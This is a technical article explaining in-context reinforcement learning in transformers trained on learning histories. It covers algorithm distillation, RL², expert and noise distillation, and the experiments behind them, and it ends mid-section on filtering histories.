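# In-context reinforcement learning in transformers trained on learning histories

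## Reinforcement learning, sequence prediction and learning from context

In in-context reinforcement learning, a neural network improves at a task through trial and error while its weights stay fixed. It can improve because its input includes its earlier attempts. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a network only to predict the next action in logs of other algorithms learning. They then froze its weights and found that its scores on unseen tasks rose from one episode to the next.

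### Tasks, rewards and the cost of exploring

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning concerned with learning to act by trial and error. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) includes a test in a small maze with a target somewhere inside it, which can illustrate the basic terms. The *task* is this particular maze with this particular target. At every time step the agent, which chooses the moves, receives an *observation*, here a camera image of the view ahead, and picks an *action*, such as a step or a turn. The environment returns a *reward*, a single number: +1 for reaching the target, −0.001 for hitting a wall, and −0.04 for each time step. An *episode* is one run through the maze, with a limit of 250 steps. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Many authors discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$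 a little below 1.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns probabilities to the agent's next action based on what it has observed, and RL algorithms search for a policy with a high expected return. The standard formal model of a task is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. In the maze, the agent doesn't observe the full state, because the camera image doesn't show the whole layout and usually doesn't show the target. To do well in a new maze, a policy therefore has to depend on what happened earlier as well as on the current image.

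It also has to divide its time. In a strange maze the agent must explore, which costs steps, and once it has found the target it should exploit what it knows and go straight there. Statisticians study this trade-off in a simpler setting, the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. Suppose a machine has two arms. Arm A pays 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing; arm B pays 1 with probability 0.7. The player knows neither number. *Regret* measures what the player's ignorance costs:

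$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\right)$$

where $\mu^*$ is the expected reward of the best arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the arm the player pulled at time $t$. Every pull of B adds 0.2. A player who tosses a coin before each of 100 pulls ends with an expected regret of 10, and one who never leaves B ends with 20.

The second outcome is easier to reach than it looks. Take a greedy player, who always pulls the arm with the higher estimated payoff and who starts by expecting 0.5 from each. If this player happens to try B first and wins, the estimate for B rises above 0.5, and with more pulls it will usually settle near 0.7. The estimate for A stays at 0.5, because the player never collects any evidence about A. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, describe the same trap with three arms. Two well-known rules avoid it:

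- **Upper confidence bound (UCB):** pull the arm with the largest $\hat\mu_i + c\sqrt{2\log t / T_i}$, where $\hat\mu_i$ is the arm's average payoff so far, $T_i$ the number of times the player has pulled it, and $c$ a constant.
- **Thompson sampling:** draw one plausible payoff rate for each arm from the current beliefs about it, and pull the arm with the highest draw.

The second term in UCB is a bonus for uncertainty that shrinks as an arm is pulled more often. Thompson sampling, which was proposed in 1933 for allocating patients in clinical trials, explores through the spread of its beliefs. If all payoff rates were equally likely at the start, then after $s$ successes and $f$ failures the belief about an arm is a beta distribution with parameters $s+1$ and $f+1$, which narrows with more pulls. The rule picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so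 far. Russo and colleagues give the example of a player who is confident that two arms have payoff rates of about 0.6 and 0.4, and who has tried a third only a few times, with an estimate of 0.4. Thompson sampling picks the three with probabilities of roughly 0.82, 0 and 0.18, because the second arm is almost certainly worse than the first, while the third might turn out to be better.

### Predicting the next action

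A causal transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, takes a sequence of items (tokens) and outputs a probability distribution over the next one. Its central operation is attention. From each token $i$ a layer computes three vectors, a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and then forms

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\langle q_i, k_j\rangle\right) v_j$$

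so that the output at position $i$ is a weighted average of the values at earlier positions and its own, with the most weight on tokens whose keys best match the query. The restriction $j \le i$ is the causal mask; it keeps later items out of every prediction. The *context window* is the stretch of recent input that the model can use. Anything older has no effect on the output.

Nothing in this requires the tokens to be words. They can equally be observations, actions and rewards from a log of some agent at work, and a model that predicts the next action in such a log is also a policy, since one can sample an action from its output, carry it out, and append the result to the sequence. Training a policy in this way, by adjusting its parameters $\theta$ to make the logged actions probable, is *behaviour cloning*. The quantity to minimise is

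$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log P_\theta\left(a_t \mid \text{context}_t\right)$$

and the rewards have no special place in it. A clone of an expert will tend to play like the expert, and a clone of a beginner like the beginner.

Minimising this loss by gradient descent is *in-weights learning*, because it changes the model's parameters. Large language models also show *in-context learning*, in which the parameters stay fixed and the output changes because the input does. For example, a prompt with a few solved examples leads the model to solve the next one the same way. In most familiar cases somebody supplies the examples. Laskin and colleagues distinguish the less common case in which a model learns from its own behaviour by trial and error. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, call its observable sign *in-context improvement*, meaning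 that performance rises as information about the task accumulates in the context. The term has since spread beyond purpose-built models. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) applies it to a frozen language model whose prompt contains the text of its past attempts, each followed by its reward.

### Why earlier action predictors did not improve with practice

By 2022 several groups had trained transformers to predict actions, with good results, but none of the models got better at a new task by practising it. The reasons differ between systems.

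*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) added the *return-to-go*, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode, before each state in the log. The model learned to predict actions given the return that followed them. In use, the user sets a target return, the model produces actions that tend to go with it, and after each step the program subtracts the reward just earned from the target. When trained on poor data, this method can perform much better than plain behaviour cloning. In one test, the agent had to pick up a key in a first room, cross an empty second room and reach a door in a third, with a reward only at the end. Random actions succeeded 3.1% of the time. After training on 10,000 random trajectories, a behaviour-cloning model succeeded in 1.6% of attempts and Decision Transformer in 94.6%.

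A return-conditioned predictor can therefore perform far better than the average of its data. But it does not improve after training ends, so its tenth attempt at a task goes no better than its first. In the key test, the context held only the current episode, and in the Atari video games it held only the last 30 steps (50 in Pong), so nothing carried over from earlier attempts. The target return could not make up for this, because it specifies the result the operator wants and contains no evidence about what the task is.

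Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, extended the approach to 41 Atari games with a single set of weights. Their data recorded learning because it came from the training runs of DQN, a standard deep RL algorithm. They used two runs per game, each with a million steps from each of 50 successive versions of the player. However, the model's input covered only four frames of play (156 tokens), which is too short a span to show the player improving. To get the model to play any of five held-out games, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned its weights.

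The training data were also a problem for Gato, a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) recorded much of their control data from RL agents while the agents were still learning, but kept only the episodes whose return reached at least 80% of the expert's. This filter was a sensible way to get a competent clone, but it removed nearly all the data that would have shown how the experts learned. Gato's context window held 1,024 tokens, but even a much longer window would have contained no direct record of which attempts had gone well, because the sequences left out rewards, as Laskin and colleagues point out. Reed and colleagues had hoped to adapt Gato to new tasks by putting demonstrations in the prompt, but too little of a demonstration would fit, so they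 too fell back on fine-tuning.

Laskin and colleagues hypothesized from these cases that an action predictor fails to improve by trial and error when its training data contain no learning, or when its context is too short to show the learning in the data. The three systems are consistent with the hypothesis but are not a test of it, because they also differ in many other ways. A proper test has to vary the data and the context length separately while holding the rest fixed.

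### RL²: learning in activations, training on reward

Networks that learn across episodes with frozen weights existed before 2022. Two groups published much the same method in November 2016. Duan and colleagues called it RL², for "fast" reinforcement learning via "slow" reinforcement learning. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues called it deep meta-reinforcement learning in *Learning to reinforcement learn*.

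Both used a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time and carries a vector of activations, the hidden state, from each step to the next. At every step the network receives the new observation, its own last action and the reward that followed. In the version of Duan and colleagues, it also receives a flag that marks the end of an episode, and it keeps its hidden state across episodes until the program draws a new task. An ordinary RL algorithm slowly adjusts the weights to maximise the total reward over all the episodes spent on one task. Under that objective, a search that lowers the reward in the first episode is worthwhile if it shortens the second. Since the tasks keep changing and call for different behaviour, the network can score well only if its actions depend on the observations and rewards it has received so far. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network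 adapts to a new task through changes in its hidden state.

In the maze experiments, Duan and colleagues trained the network with two episodes per maze and then tested it on new mazes. Its successful runs took an average of 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, though it occasionally lost track of a target it had already found and kept exploring. When they let it continue for three more episodes, the average rose slightly to about 43, so the network improved for only about as many episodes as it had been given per maze in training.

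On bandits the network performed about as well as hand-designed rules. With ten arms and 100 pulls it collected an average total reward of 83.5, against 82.4 for UCB, 76.7 for Thompson sampling, 82.8 for an approximation to the Gittins index (a classical rule that is optimal when future rewards are discounted) and 49.9 for random play. Wang and colleagues also found lower regret than UCB or Thompson sampling on two-armed bandits. When they removed only the reward from the network's input, performance fell to chance. In another of their experiments, one of ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. An eleventh arm gave at most 1, but the exact amount identified the best arm. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm first, at a small loss, and then went straight to the best arm. Neither UCB nor Thompson sampling can use such a clue, so the network had learned a strategy suited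 to its family of tasks.

RL² did worst relative to the designed rules on the largest bandit problem, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, where it collected a reward of 438.9 and the Gittins rule collected 463.7. To find out whether the network or the outer training algorithm was responsible, Duan and colleagues trained the same architecture by supervised learning on records of the Gittins rule's choices. It matched the rule's performance, so the network could represent the better strategy and training on reward had failed to find it. They treated this as a diagnostic, but it is also an early example of a network learning to explore and adapt by imitation, though only on bandits and from a near-optimal teacher.

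RL² and algorithm distillation, the method of Laskin and colleagues, use different training signals. RL² trains the network to maximise reward. Weights that make the network learn quickly lead to more reward, so the outer algorithm favours them, and it is not very surprising when learning appears. In algorithm distillation, reward is part of the input, and the loss measures only errors in predicting another learner's next action. The transformer is never rewarded for reaching a goal. If it nevertheless gets better at reaching goals while its weights are fixed, prediction alone has produced something that behaves like an RL algorithm. The result therefore bears on learned optimization, the possibility that training builds into a model an optimization process that runs when the model is used.

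## How algorithm distillation works and what it achieved

An RL agent's next action depends on its past observations, actions and rewards. An ordinary policy uses only a short stretch of this history, often just the current observation. Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind call a policy an *algorithm* when the stretch is long enough to span the agent's learning, usually several episodes, because the policy then determines how behaviour changes with experience. An RL algorithm in this sense is a function from histories to action probabilities, so a network can learn to imitate it from examples, like any other policy. Algorithm distillation (AD) is behaviour cloning applied to these long histories.

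### From learning histories to a loss

The transformer's training examples come from ordinary RL. For each of $N$ tasks, drawn at random from a family, Laskin and colleagues trained a separate agent with its own network until it had mastered the task. They saved every observation, action and reward in order, from the agent's first untrained episode to its last. The transformer was trained only on these logs.

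The method does not depend on a particular source algorithm. For the grid worlds described below, the source was A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which makes actions more probable when they turn out better than expected. A3C runs many copies of the agent, called actors, in parallel and pools their experience. Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 learning histories from A3C with 100 actors and, for a task with camera images, 4,000 histories from a version of DQN with 16 actors. They saved each actor's log separately, so the actor in one log can improve because of something another actor found.

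Collecting the histories is the most demanding part. Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* that it requires training a thousand or more separate agents, and that RL training is unstable and sensitive to its settings.

The transformer, with parameters $\theta$, then learns to predict the actions in the logs. The loss is the one used in behaviour cloning, summed over all the histories:

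$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\left(a_{n,t} \mid h_{n,t},\, o_{n,t}\right)$$

Here $n$ indexes the histories and $t$ the steps within a history, which ends at step $T$. The source agent took action $a_{n,t}$ at step $t$, just after receiving observation $o_{n,t}$. The log $h_{n,t}$ contains the observation, action and reward from every earlier step of history $n$. $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the logged action. A model that spreads its probability evenly over five actions has a loss of $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ at each step, while one that gives the logged action a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11.

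Rewards enter the training loss only as part of the history, where they help the model predict actions. If a log shows a reward of 1 in some corner of a grid, the source agent will tend to return to that corner in later episodes, and a model that has learned this pattern will have a lower loss.

The formula conditions on the whole history, but the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the input's length. Laskin and colleagues therefore trained on windows of $c$ consecutive steps, with $c$ smaller than $T$, cut from random places in the histories and long enough to span several episodes. In *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026) re-implemented AD as a baseline for a method with compressed memory. In their simplest grid world, a history is 1,000 steps long, or 50 episodes of 20 steps. The window holds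 80 steps, or four episodes, and takes up 240 tokens, because each step needs one token each for the observation, the action and the reward. A window thus covers less than a tenth of the source agent's training, and it has no label to show where in the history it begins.

This training should produce a model that learns because the source agent is usually a little better at the end of a window than at the beginning. To predict the later actions accurately, the model has to infer from the earlier steps how well the agent was playing and how its play was about to improve. Laskin and colleagues say that the model thereby distils a *policy improvement operator*, a mapping from the behaviour recorded in the context to slightly better behaviour. This argument concerns which predictor would achieve a low loss, and whether gradient descent finds such a predictor is an empirical question.

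The transformer was small, with four layers and an embedding size of 64. Those layers had a little over a million weights, about a thousandth of Gato's. To discourage overfitting, the researchers hid a random 30% of the input tokens during training (50% in the hardest grid world). In-context learning appeared at every network size they tried, although deeper and wider networks did better. It also appeared, more weakly, when they replaced the transformer with an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network.

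### Running the model on a new task

At test time the weights stay fixed and the context starts empty. The program draws a task, lets the model act in it, and appends each observation, action and reward to the context. The context carries over from one episode to the next, and once it holds $c$ steps, each new step replaces the oldest. All the model's evidence about the task therefore comes from its own attempts.

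The training loss measures only how accurately the model predicts the source agent's actions, including its early mistakes. Unlike Decision Transformer, the model is not given a target return. Laskin and colleagues write that return maximisation "emerges" from modelling the histories. The source agents improved over time, so an accurate continuation of one of their logs improves too. By the same reasoning, a model trained on logs of an algorithm that learned to avoid the goal should become steadily better at avoiding it.

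### The test environments

Laskin and colleagues wanted environments with many tasks, so that a model could not succeed by memorising one. They also wanted the task to be hard to infer from the observations, so that the agent would have to discover it by trial and error. Finally, several episodes had to fit into the context, which ruled out Atari games, where a single episode can run to thousands of steps.

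**Dark Room** is a 9 × 9 grid with an invisible goal in one cell. The agent starts each 20-step episode in the centre and observes only its own coordinates. At each step it can move left, right, up or down, or stay put, and it earns a reward of 1 if it is on the goal cell and 0 otherwise. The goal stays in the same cell across episodes, and each of the 81 possible goal cells defines a separate task. An agent that knows where the goal is can reach it in at most eight steps. Without that knowledge, it may have to search all 80 cells other than the starting cell. It can visit at most 20 of them per episode, so even a perfect search takes at least four episodes in the worst case.

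**Dark Room (Hard)** enlarges the grid to 17 × 17 and gives a reward of 1 only once, when the agent reaches the goal.

In **Dark Key-to-Door**, the agent has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a 9 × 9 grid, with a reward of 1 for each. It starts in a random cell and has 50 steps. The key and the door can each be in any of the 81 cells, so there are 6,561 tasks. In the version used in *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024), the observation doesn't show whether the agent has picked up the key, so the agent can tell only from the reward in its recent history.

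**Watermaze** is a three-dimensional simulation based on the Morris water maze, a classic test of spatial memory in which a rat swims to find a hidden platform. The model receives 72 × 96 colour images from the agent's point of view and chooses among eight combinations of moving and turning. Coloured patterns on the walls serve as landmarks. The agent starts in the centre and has 50 steps. The platform rises into view only when the agent finds it, which earns a reward of 1. The platform can be anywhere in a continuous space, so the number of tasks is unlimited.

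### A Dark Room run by hand

The following run is invented for illustration and uses the four-episode window of Ma and colleagues. The grid's columns and rows are numbered from 1 to 9, so each episode starts at (5, 5), and the hidden goal is at (7, 8), two steps to the right and three up. Each step in the context consists of an observation such as (5, 5), an action such as *right*, and a reward, usually 0.

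| Moment | What the window holds | Rewards of 1 in the window |
|---|---|---|
| Start of episode 2 | Episode 1: a wander through the lower left of the grid | 0 of 20 |
| Start of episode 5 | Episodes 1 to 3: no success. Episode 4: the agent strays onto (7, 8) at step 13 and off again | 1 of 80 |
| Start of episode 30 | Episodes 26 to 29: each time, five steps to (7, 8) and then *stay* | 64 of 80 |

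At the first step, the context contains only the observation (5, 5). Because the training windows began at random points in the histories, the logs that match this context include both beginners moving at random and experts heading for goals all over the grid. The best prediction averages over all of them and gives the four directions nearly equal probability, so the agent wanders. By the start of episode 2, it has gone 20 steps without a reward, while an expert would have reached its goal within eight. The context now resembles a beginner's log, so the model predicts a beginner's actions and the agent keeps wandering.

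In episode 4, a single reward of 1 enters the context window next to the coordinates (7, 8). In the source histories, behaviour after such an event tends to drift towards the rewarded cell, so at the start of episode 5 the model gives somewhat more probability to *up* and *right*. If the agent then reaches the goal at step 11 and spends eight steps there before the episode ends, that episode also becomes part of the model's input. Episodes with that much success are usually followed by better ones in the source histories, so the model's predictions shift towards further improvement, and each improved episode is added to the input in turn.

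By episode 30 the agent walks straight to the goal and stays there, earning a return of 16, the maximum for this goal. The discovery in episode 4 dropped out of the window during episode 8, and the model can still find the goal only because every later success recorded its location again. If the agent missed the goal four episodes in a row, the window would no longer contain its location and the agent would have to search again. Ma and colleagues deliberately caused this kind of loss in a bandit task by inserting 50 irrelevant steps halfway through. A model whose window was too short to include anything before those steps had to explore the arms again.

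An experiment by Laskin and colleagues supports the view that AD's improvement builds on whatever its context contains. In Dark Room, they prefilled the context with a source agent's play on a held-out task, taken from different points in its training, from nearly random to nearly expert. AD improved from every starting point until its play was close to optimal, and it got there sooner when the initial play was better. A model trained only on expert play largely stayed at the intermediate levels, as would a model that only matched the play in its context.

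### AD against RL² and the source algorithm

For the main comparison, Laskin and colleagues trained networks with five random seeds and evaluated each network with 20 test seeds, for 100 runs per environment. Each run kept the same task throughout, for 1,000 episodes in the Dark environments and 160 in Watermaze. AD's return rose over the episodes in all four environments.

RL² served as an approximate upper bound on what algorithm distillation (AD) could reach. RL² trained on reward, which the test measures, and could act in the environments for a billion steps, while AD had only a fixed set of logs. AD still matched the final performance of RL² in the Dark environments and came within 13% of it in Watermaze.

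Matching RL² does not by itself show that AD played optimally. On the largest bandit problem of Duan and colleagues, training on reward failed to find a strategy that the network could represent, and something similar could have happened here. The evidence is stronger for Dark Key-to-Door, where Laskin and colleagues describe AD's return as near-optimal.

AD needed far fewer steps than its source algorithm, A3C or DQN, to reach a high return on a new task, but the source algorithm eventually reached a slightly higher return. AD was faster partly because each training log followed a single actor that also benefited from other actors' experience. The source algorithm trained a separate network for each task, while AD handled all the tasks in an environment with one fixed set of weights. AD's small deficit is therefore consistent with a model that learned the source's way of improving quite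 well but executes the final policy a little less precisely.

### How much the environments test

Laskin and colleagues associate each grid world with an ability that an RL algorithm needs. For Dark Room it is *credit assignment*, working out which earlier actions led to a reward. AD receives only the reward for each step, never the episode's total, yet it ends up collecting high totals, which they interpret as a sign that it assigns credit. The test is easy because the reward arrives while the agent stands on the goal and appears right next to the goal's coordinates in the context, so there is hardly any delay to account for. *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, stresses that one rewarded episode is enough to reveal the whole task.

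Dark Key-to-Door is slightly harder, because the agent must find the key before the door. But credit assignment is easier than in Decision Transformer's three-room test, because the agent receives a reward as soon as it finds the key. None of the four environments tests whether AD can trace a reward back to an action that seemed to have no effect at the time.

Dark Room (Hard) is meant to test exploration. Almost all the rewards in its histories are zeros, yet AD learned to search until it found the goal and then return to it. It learned better with *label smoothing*, which spreads part of the target probability (here 0.2) evenly over all actions and gives the rest to the logged action. Smoothing makes the model less certain, so it samples more varied actions, and some of the exploration may therefore come from this setting rather than from the histories. Success here also doesn't show that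 the search was efficient, because A3C explores by acting partly at random and an accurate imitation of it would do the same.

The evidence on generalization is stronger, but also limited in scope. Fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 Key-to-Door tasks occurred in training, so most test tasks were new. AD solved them almost optimally, which it cannot have done by storing a solution for each task. But with close to 2,000 random pairs of key and door positions, each cell will have held the key in roughly two dozen training tasks and the door in about as many, so only the combination was new in the unseen tasks. Laskin and colleagues accordingly call this *in-distribution* generalization. Among their experiments, only a bandit test with shifted rewards went beyond it.

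Watermaze is harder because the model has to work out its position from images, and because the platform can be anywhere, so a test location will almost never match a training location exactly. AD's success there shows that the method doesn't need coordinates as input. But the test locations still lie among the training locations, in the same maze with the same walls, and the agent again has to find only a single place.

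### Later implementations

Other groups have since rebuilt AD with a different source algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used method that limits how much the policy can change in one update. Ma and colleagues held back a tenth of the 81 Dark Room goals from training, and AD still learned in context to find them. The basic result therefore does not depend on A3C or DeepMind's code.

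AD also works on tasks other than finding places in a room. Son, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, tested it on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks with continuous movements. For each type of task, they used 50 arrangements of the arm, object and goal for training and another 50 for testing. Within 200,000 steps, AD reached success rates of 86% at reaching a point, 88% at pushing an object, 96% at picking up an object and placing it, 67% at sweeping and 73% at inserting a peg from the side. These tasks require much more precise control than a grid world but less exploration, because Meta-World gives a graded reward at every step, designed for each type of task, while the Dark environments give no reward at most steps.

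Laskin and colleagues name long episodes as AD's main limitation. Computation rises quickly with the length of the context window. Ma and colleagues found that their AD model needed about 145 million arithmetic operations to choose one action with a window of 240 tokens in Dark Room. With 1,200 tokens in Meta-World, a network of nearly the same size needed 1.84 billion, so five times the window took about thirteen times the computation. They address this by compressing older experience into a few learned vectors. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) uses Mamba, a type of sequence model whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the input.

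The source algorithm also limits AD. In Dark Key-to-Door, DeepMind's model had come close to the optimum, but the AD model of Ma and colleagues earned less than competing methods that receive optimal actions or desired returns as extra information. Ma and colleagues attribute this to their source algorithm, PPO. It had such trouble finding the key and the door that they gave it its last eight observations as input, and its histories were still far from optimal. Son and colleagues describe a related weakness that affects even histories that end well. Algorithms like PPO change their policy gradually, so an agent that has just discovered something better keeps repeating inferior actions for a while, and a model trained to predict its actions learns the same delay.

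## What the training histories must contain

Laskin and colleagues had suggested that earlier action predictors didn't improve with practice either because their training data contained no learning or because their contexts were too short to show it. With AD, they could test both explanations by removing one ingredient at a time and leaving the rest of the method unchanged.

### Logs without learning

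Laskin and colleagues trained a second model on data that showed no learning, the logs of agents that had already mastered their tasks. They call this *expert distillation* (ED). Like Gato, ED learns from experts, but its input includes rewards and its context spans several episodes. It has the same architecture as AD, so any difference in performance between the two comes from the data.

ED failed to explore in most settings. In Dark Room, Dark Room (Hard) and Watermaze, its return stayed flat or fell across episodes. In Dark Key-to-Door, its return rose slightly, which Laskin and colleagues attributed to luck because each episode starts in a random cell and ED sometimes started close to the key. On a ten-armed bandit, ED beat random play but did not reliably learn which arm to pull.

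An expert that knows where the goal is doesn't search for it, so its logs contain no searching. On a new task ED has to search, and its context soon fills with unrewarded steps unlike anything in its training data. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) reduces the problem to three doors, one of which hides a reward. A teacher who knows the right door always opens it. A student that has only copied the teacher, and has nothing in its context to identify the task, can do no better than pick at random, which succeeds a third of the time. If the training data also include contexts in which someone tried doors A and B without finding the reward, paired with the teacher's choice of door C on the same task, the student learns to rule doors out and its behaviour approaches Thompson sampling. The teacher acts the same way in both cases, but expert logs are misleading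 because its actions depend on knowledge of the task that the logs don't record.

The test with a prefilled context suggests a further weakness of ED. Given a context of mediocre play, ED roughly maintained that level, while AD improved on it. (According to the paper's text, ED maintained the policy; according to a figure caption, it improved slightly first.) Mediocre play in Dark Room will usually include a few rewarded steps, which reveal the goal, so a model that had learned to infer the goal from its context would have gone straight there. ED may instead have learned to repeat whatever action the context shows for the current cell. This rule predicts expert logs very well because an expert takes much the same route in every episode, but it reproduces mediocre play when that is what the context contains.

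ED's training data contain neither improvement nor bad play of any kind, so comparing ED with AD does not separate the effects of the two. Experiments with artificial histories, described below, come closer to separating them.

### Improvement that fits into the context

Laskin and colleagues tested the second reason by training versions of AD with context windows of different lengths. The first signs of in-context learning appeared when the window was about as long as one episode, and AD needed a window of two to four episodes to become near-optimal. A one-episode window can carry some information from one episode to the next because, at the start of a new episode, it still holds most of the previous one.

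This test took place in Dark Room according to the paper's text, but in Dark Key-to-Door according to the figure caption. The result in episodes is the same either way, but four episodes are 80 steps in Dark Room and 200 in Key-to-Door. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* cites the finding as 200 steps, which fits Key-to-Door.

That work also tried much longer context windows on four simulated robot tasks, up to whole learning histories that had been thinned out. Nearly all the lengths produced in-context learning, except on a task in which a two-dimensional cheetah has to discover how fast it should run. On that task, whether the model learned in context depended on the length. Harder tasks seemed to need longer contexts, so the threshold of two to four episodes probably applies to small grid worlds rather than to tasks in general.

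A window can span several episodes and still show hardly any progress if the source algorithm learns slowly. One remedy is to skip episodes. Laskin and colleagues ran A3C with a single actor on 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks for 2,000 episodes each and kept only every tenth episode. The resulting 200-episode histories improved about ten times as fast, and AD trained on them learned new tasks much faster than A3C had. Because A3C used a single actor, parallel actors cannot be the only source of AD's speed. In the robot experiments, however, keeping too few episodes made in-context learning unstable.

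### Many different tasks

A model trained on only a few tasks can predict its training logs by memorising where the rewards are. Laskin and colleagues tested how many tasks AD needs by training it on different numbers of Key-to-Door tasks and evaluating every model on the same held-out set for 300 episodes.

| Training tasks | Result on held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| 1, 9 or 18 | No in-context learning |
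| 37, 75 or 151 | Some improvement, but poor performance overall |
| 1,212 or 2,424 | Best performance |

The two largest sets cover about 18% and 37% of all 6,561 tasks. These figures do not separate the need for variety from the need for more data, because sets with more tasks also had more histories.

Randomly masking input tokens also counters memorisation. In a 9 × 9 grid world, masking 30% to 50% of them worked best. Laskin and colleagues used label smoothing only in Dark Room (Hard), where it helped up to a point.

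### Histories without a learner

All these experiments used the logs of real RL algorithms. Zisman and colleagues asked whether an algorithm is needed at all, and made synthetic histories by mixing random actions into a policy that already performed well. At each step the player acts at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and follows the policy with probability $1-\varepsilon$. The value of $\varepsilon$ starts at 1 and falls a little after every action until it reaches 0, where it stays for the last tenth of the data. The log therefore begins with random actions and ends with expert play, much like a learning history. In the two grid worlds the policy was an *oracle*, a program that knows where the goal is and walks there. In Watermaze the policy came from trained RL agents, so the method still required RL training but not a record of it.

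When trained on these logs with the AD method, a transformer learned in context to find new goals in all three environments. Zisman and colleagues conclude that a simulated learning process is enough for in-context RL and that distilling an actual learning algorithm isn't required.

In noise distillation, the logs come from an oracle that knows the goal from the first step, and its play improves only because a program gradually reduces the noise. The logs therefore contain no update rule for the transformer to recover and no exploration strategy beyond random movement. They do contain a regular pattern, in which play becomes steadily more purposeful and settles where rewards appear. To continue such a log, a model has to estimate how purposeful the recent play was and where it was heading. On a new task, where the model's own play fills the context, this is enough to produce improvement.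 The success of noise distillation thus weakens the inference that a model that improves in context has learned the source's RL algorithm, but it doesn't rule out that models trained on real learning histories learn more. The log of a UCB run, for instance, shows systematic trials of uncertain arms, which random noise would not supply.

Both ED and the noisy version used data from players that knew the goal, but only the noisy version worked. An expert's hidden knowledge therefore does not always prevent in-context learning in practice, provided that the logs also show play improving from poor to good.

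Zisman and colleagues then varied how quickly the noise fell in Key-to-Door, keeping the amount of data and the number of goals fixed. They spread the same total decline over 200, 2,000, 4,000 or 10,000 episodes per goal. The transformer did best with 2,000 episodes. With 200, it still beat the policy that had generated its data, but by less. They suspect that such histories contain too little exploration. With 4,000 or more, performance fell again, presumably because a single window then showed almost no progress. Because every schedule mixed good and bad play in similar proportions, these results are better evidence than the ED test that the rate of visible improvement matters, and not just the presence of bad play.

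The transformer could also outperform its teacher. When the noise never fell to zero, so that even the best play in the logs was flawed, the results were as follows:

| Environment | Mean return of the best policy in the data | Return of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 6.36 | 14.08 |
| Dark Key-to-Door | 1.0 | 1.74 |
| Watermaze | 0.52 | 0.92 |

This is less remarkable than it looks, at least in the grid worlds, where the flawed teacher was a perfect one with random actions mixed in. Random errors are spread across the possible actions, so the most common action in each situation can still be the right one, and a model that favors common actions will filter out much of the noise. A teacher that consistently made the same mistake would be a harder test. The method also broke down when the teacher was too poor. In Key-to-Door, a teacher at 30% of maximum performance rarely reached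 the door, and the model outperformed it but also struggled to find the door. With a teacher at 15%, the model failed to learn the task. Each part of a task has to succeed often enough in the data for the model to learn it.

Later work has used noise distillation to train larger models. *Vintix* (2025) used it to train a single AD model on several families of tasks at once. *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) reports that AD at this scale still generalized to unseen tasks only to a limited extent.

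Other groups have found environments in which artificial histories are a poor substitute for real ones. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared the two in a version of Dark Room with obstacles to avoid. The model trained on noisy logs failed to generalize to situations outside its training distribution, apparently because random deviations from a good route don't show how a learner finds its way around an obstacle. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, ran both methods in Minigrid, a collection of grid worlds with walls, keys, doors and lava. They trained on 400 tasks of each type and measured the average return over all test episodes on 20 new ones:

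| Minigrid task type | Real histories (AD) | Noise distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing walls, smaller grid | 0.929 | 0.152 |
| Crossing walls, larger grid | 0.865 | 0.138 |
| Clearing and unlocking a door, then picking up an object | 0.911 | 0.219 |
| Unlocking a door | 0.940 | 0.042 |
| Crossing lava, three barriers | 0.918 | 0.902 |
| Crossing lava, two barriers | 0.937 | 0.918 |

The gap is very large on four of the six types. The noise schedule may explain part of it, given how much the pace of improvement mattered in Key-to-Door. But the results are consistent with real learning histories containing something useful that random noise lacks, at least where success takes more than reaching a cell by chance.

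### Choosing among real histories

If the quality of the histories matters this much, it should help to select them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, collected 100 PPO histories for each task and gave each history two scores:

$$\text{Improvement} = \frac{\bar R + (R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}})}{2R_{\max}} \qquad\qquad \text{Stability} = 1 + \frac{\bar R_D}{R_{\max}}$$

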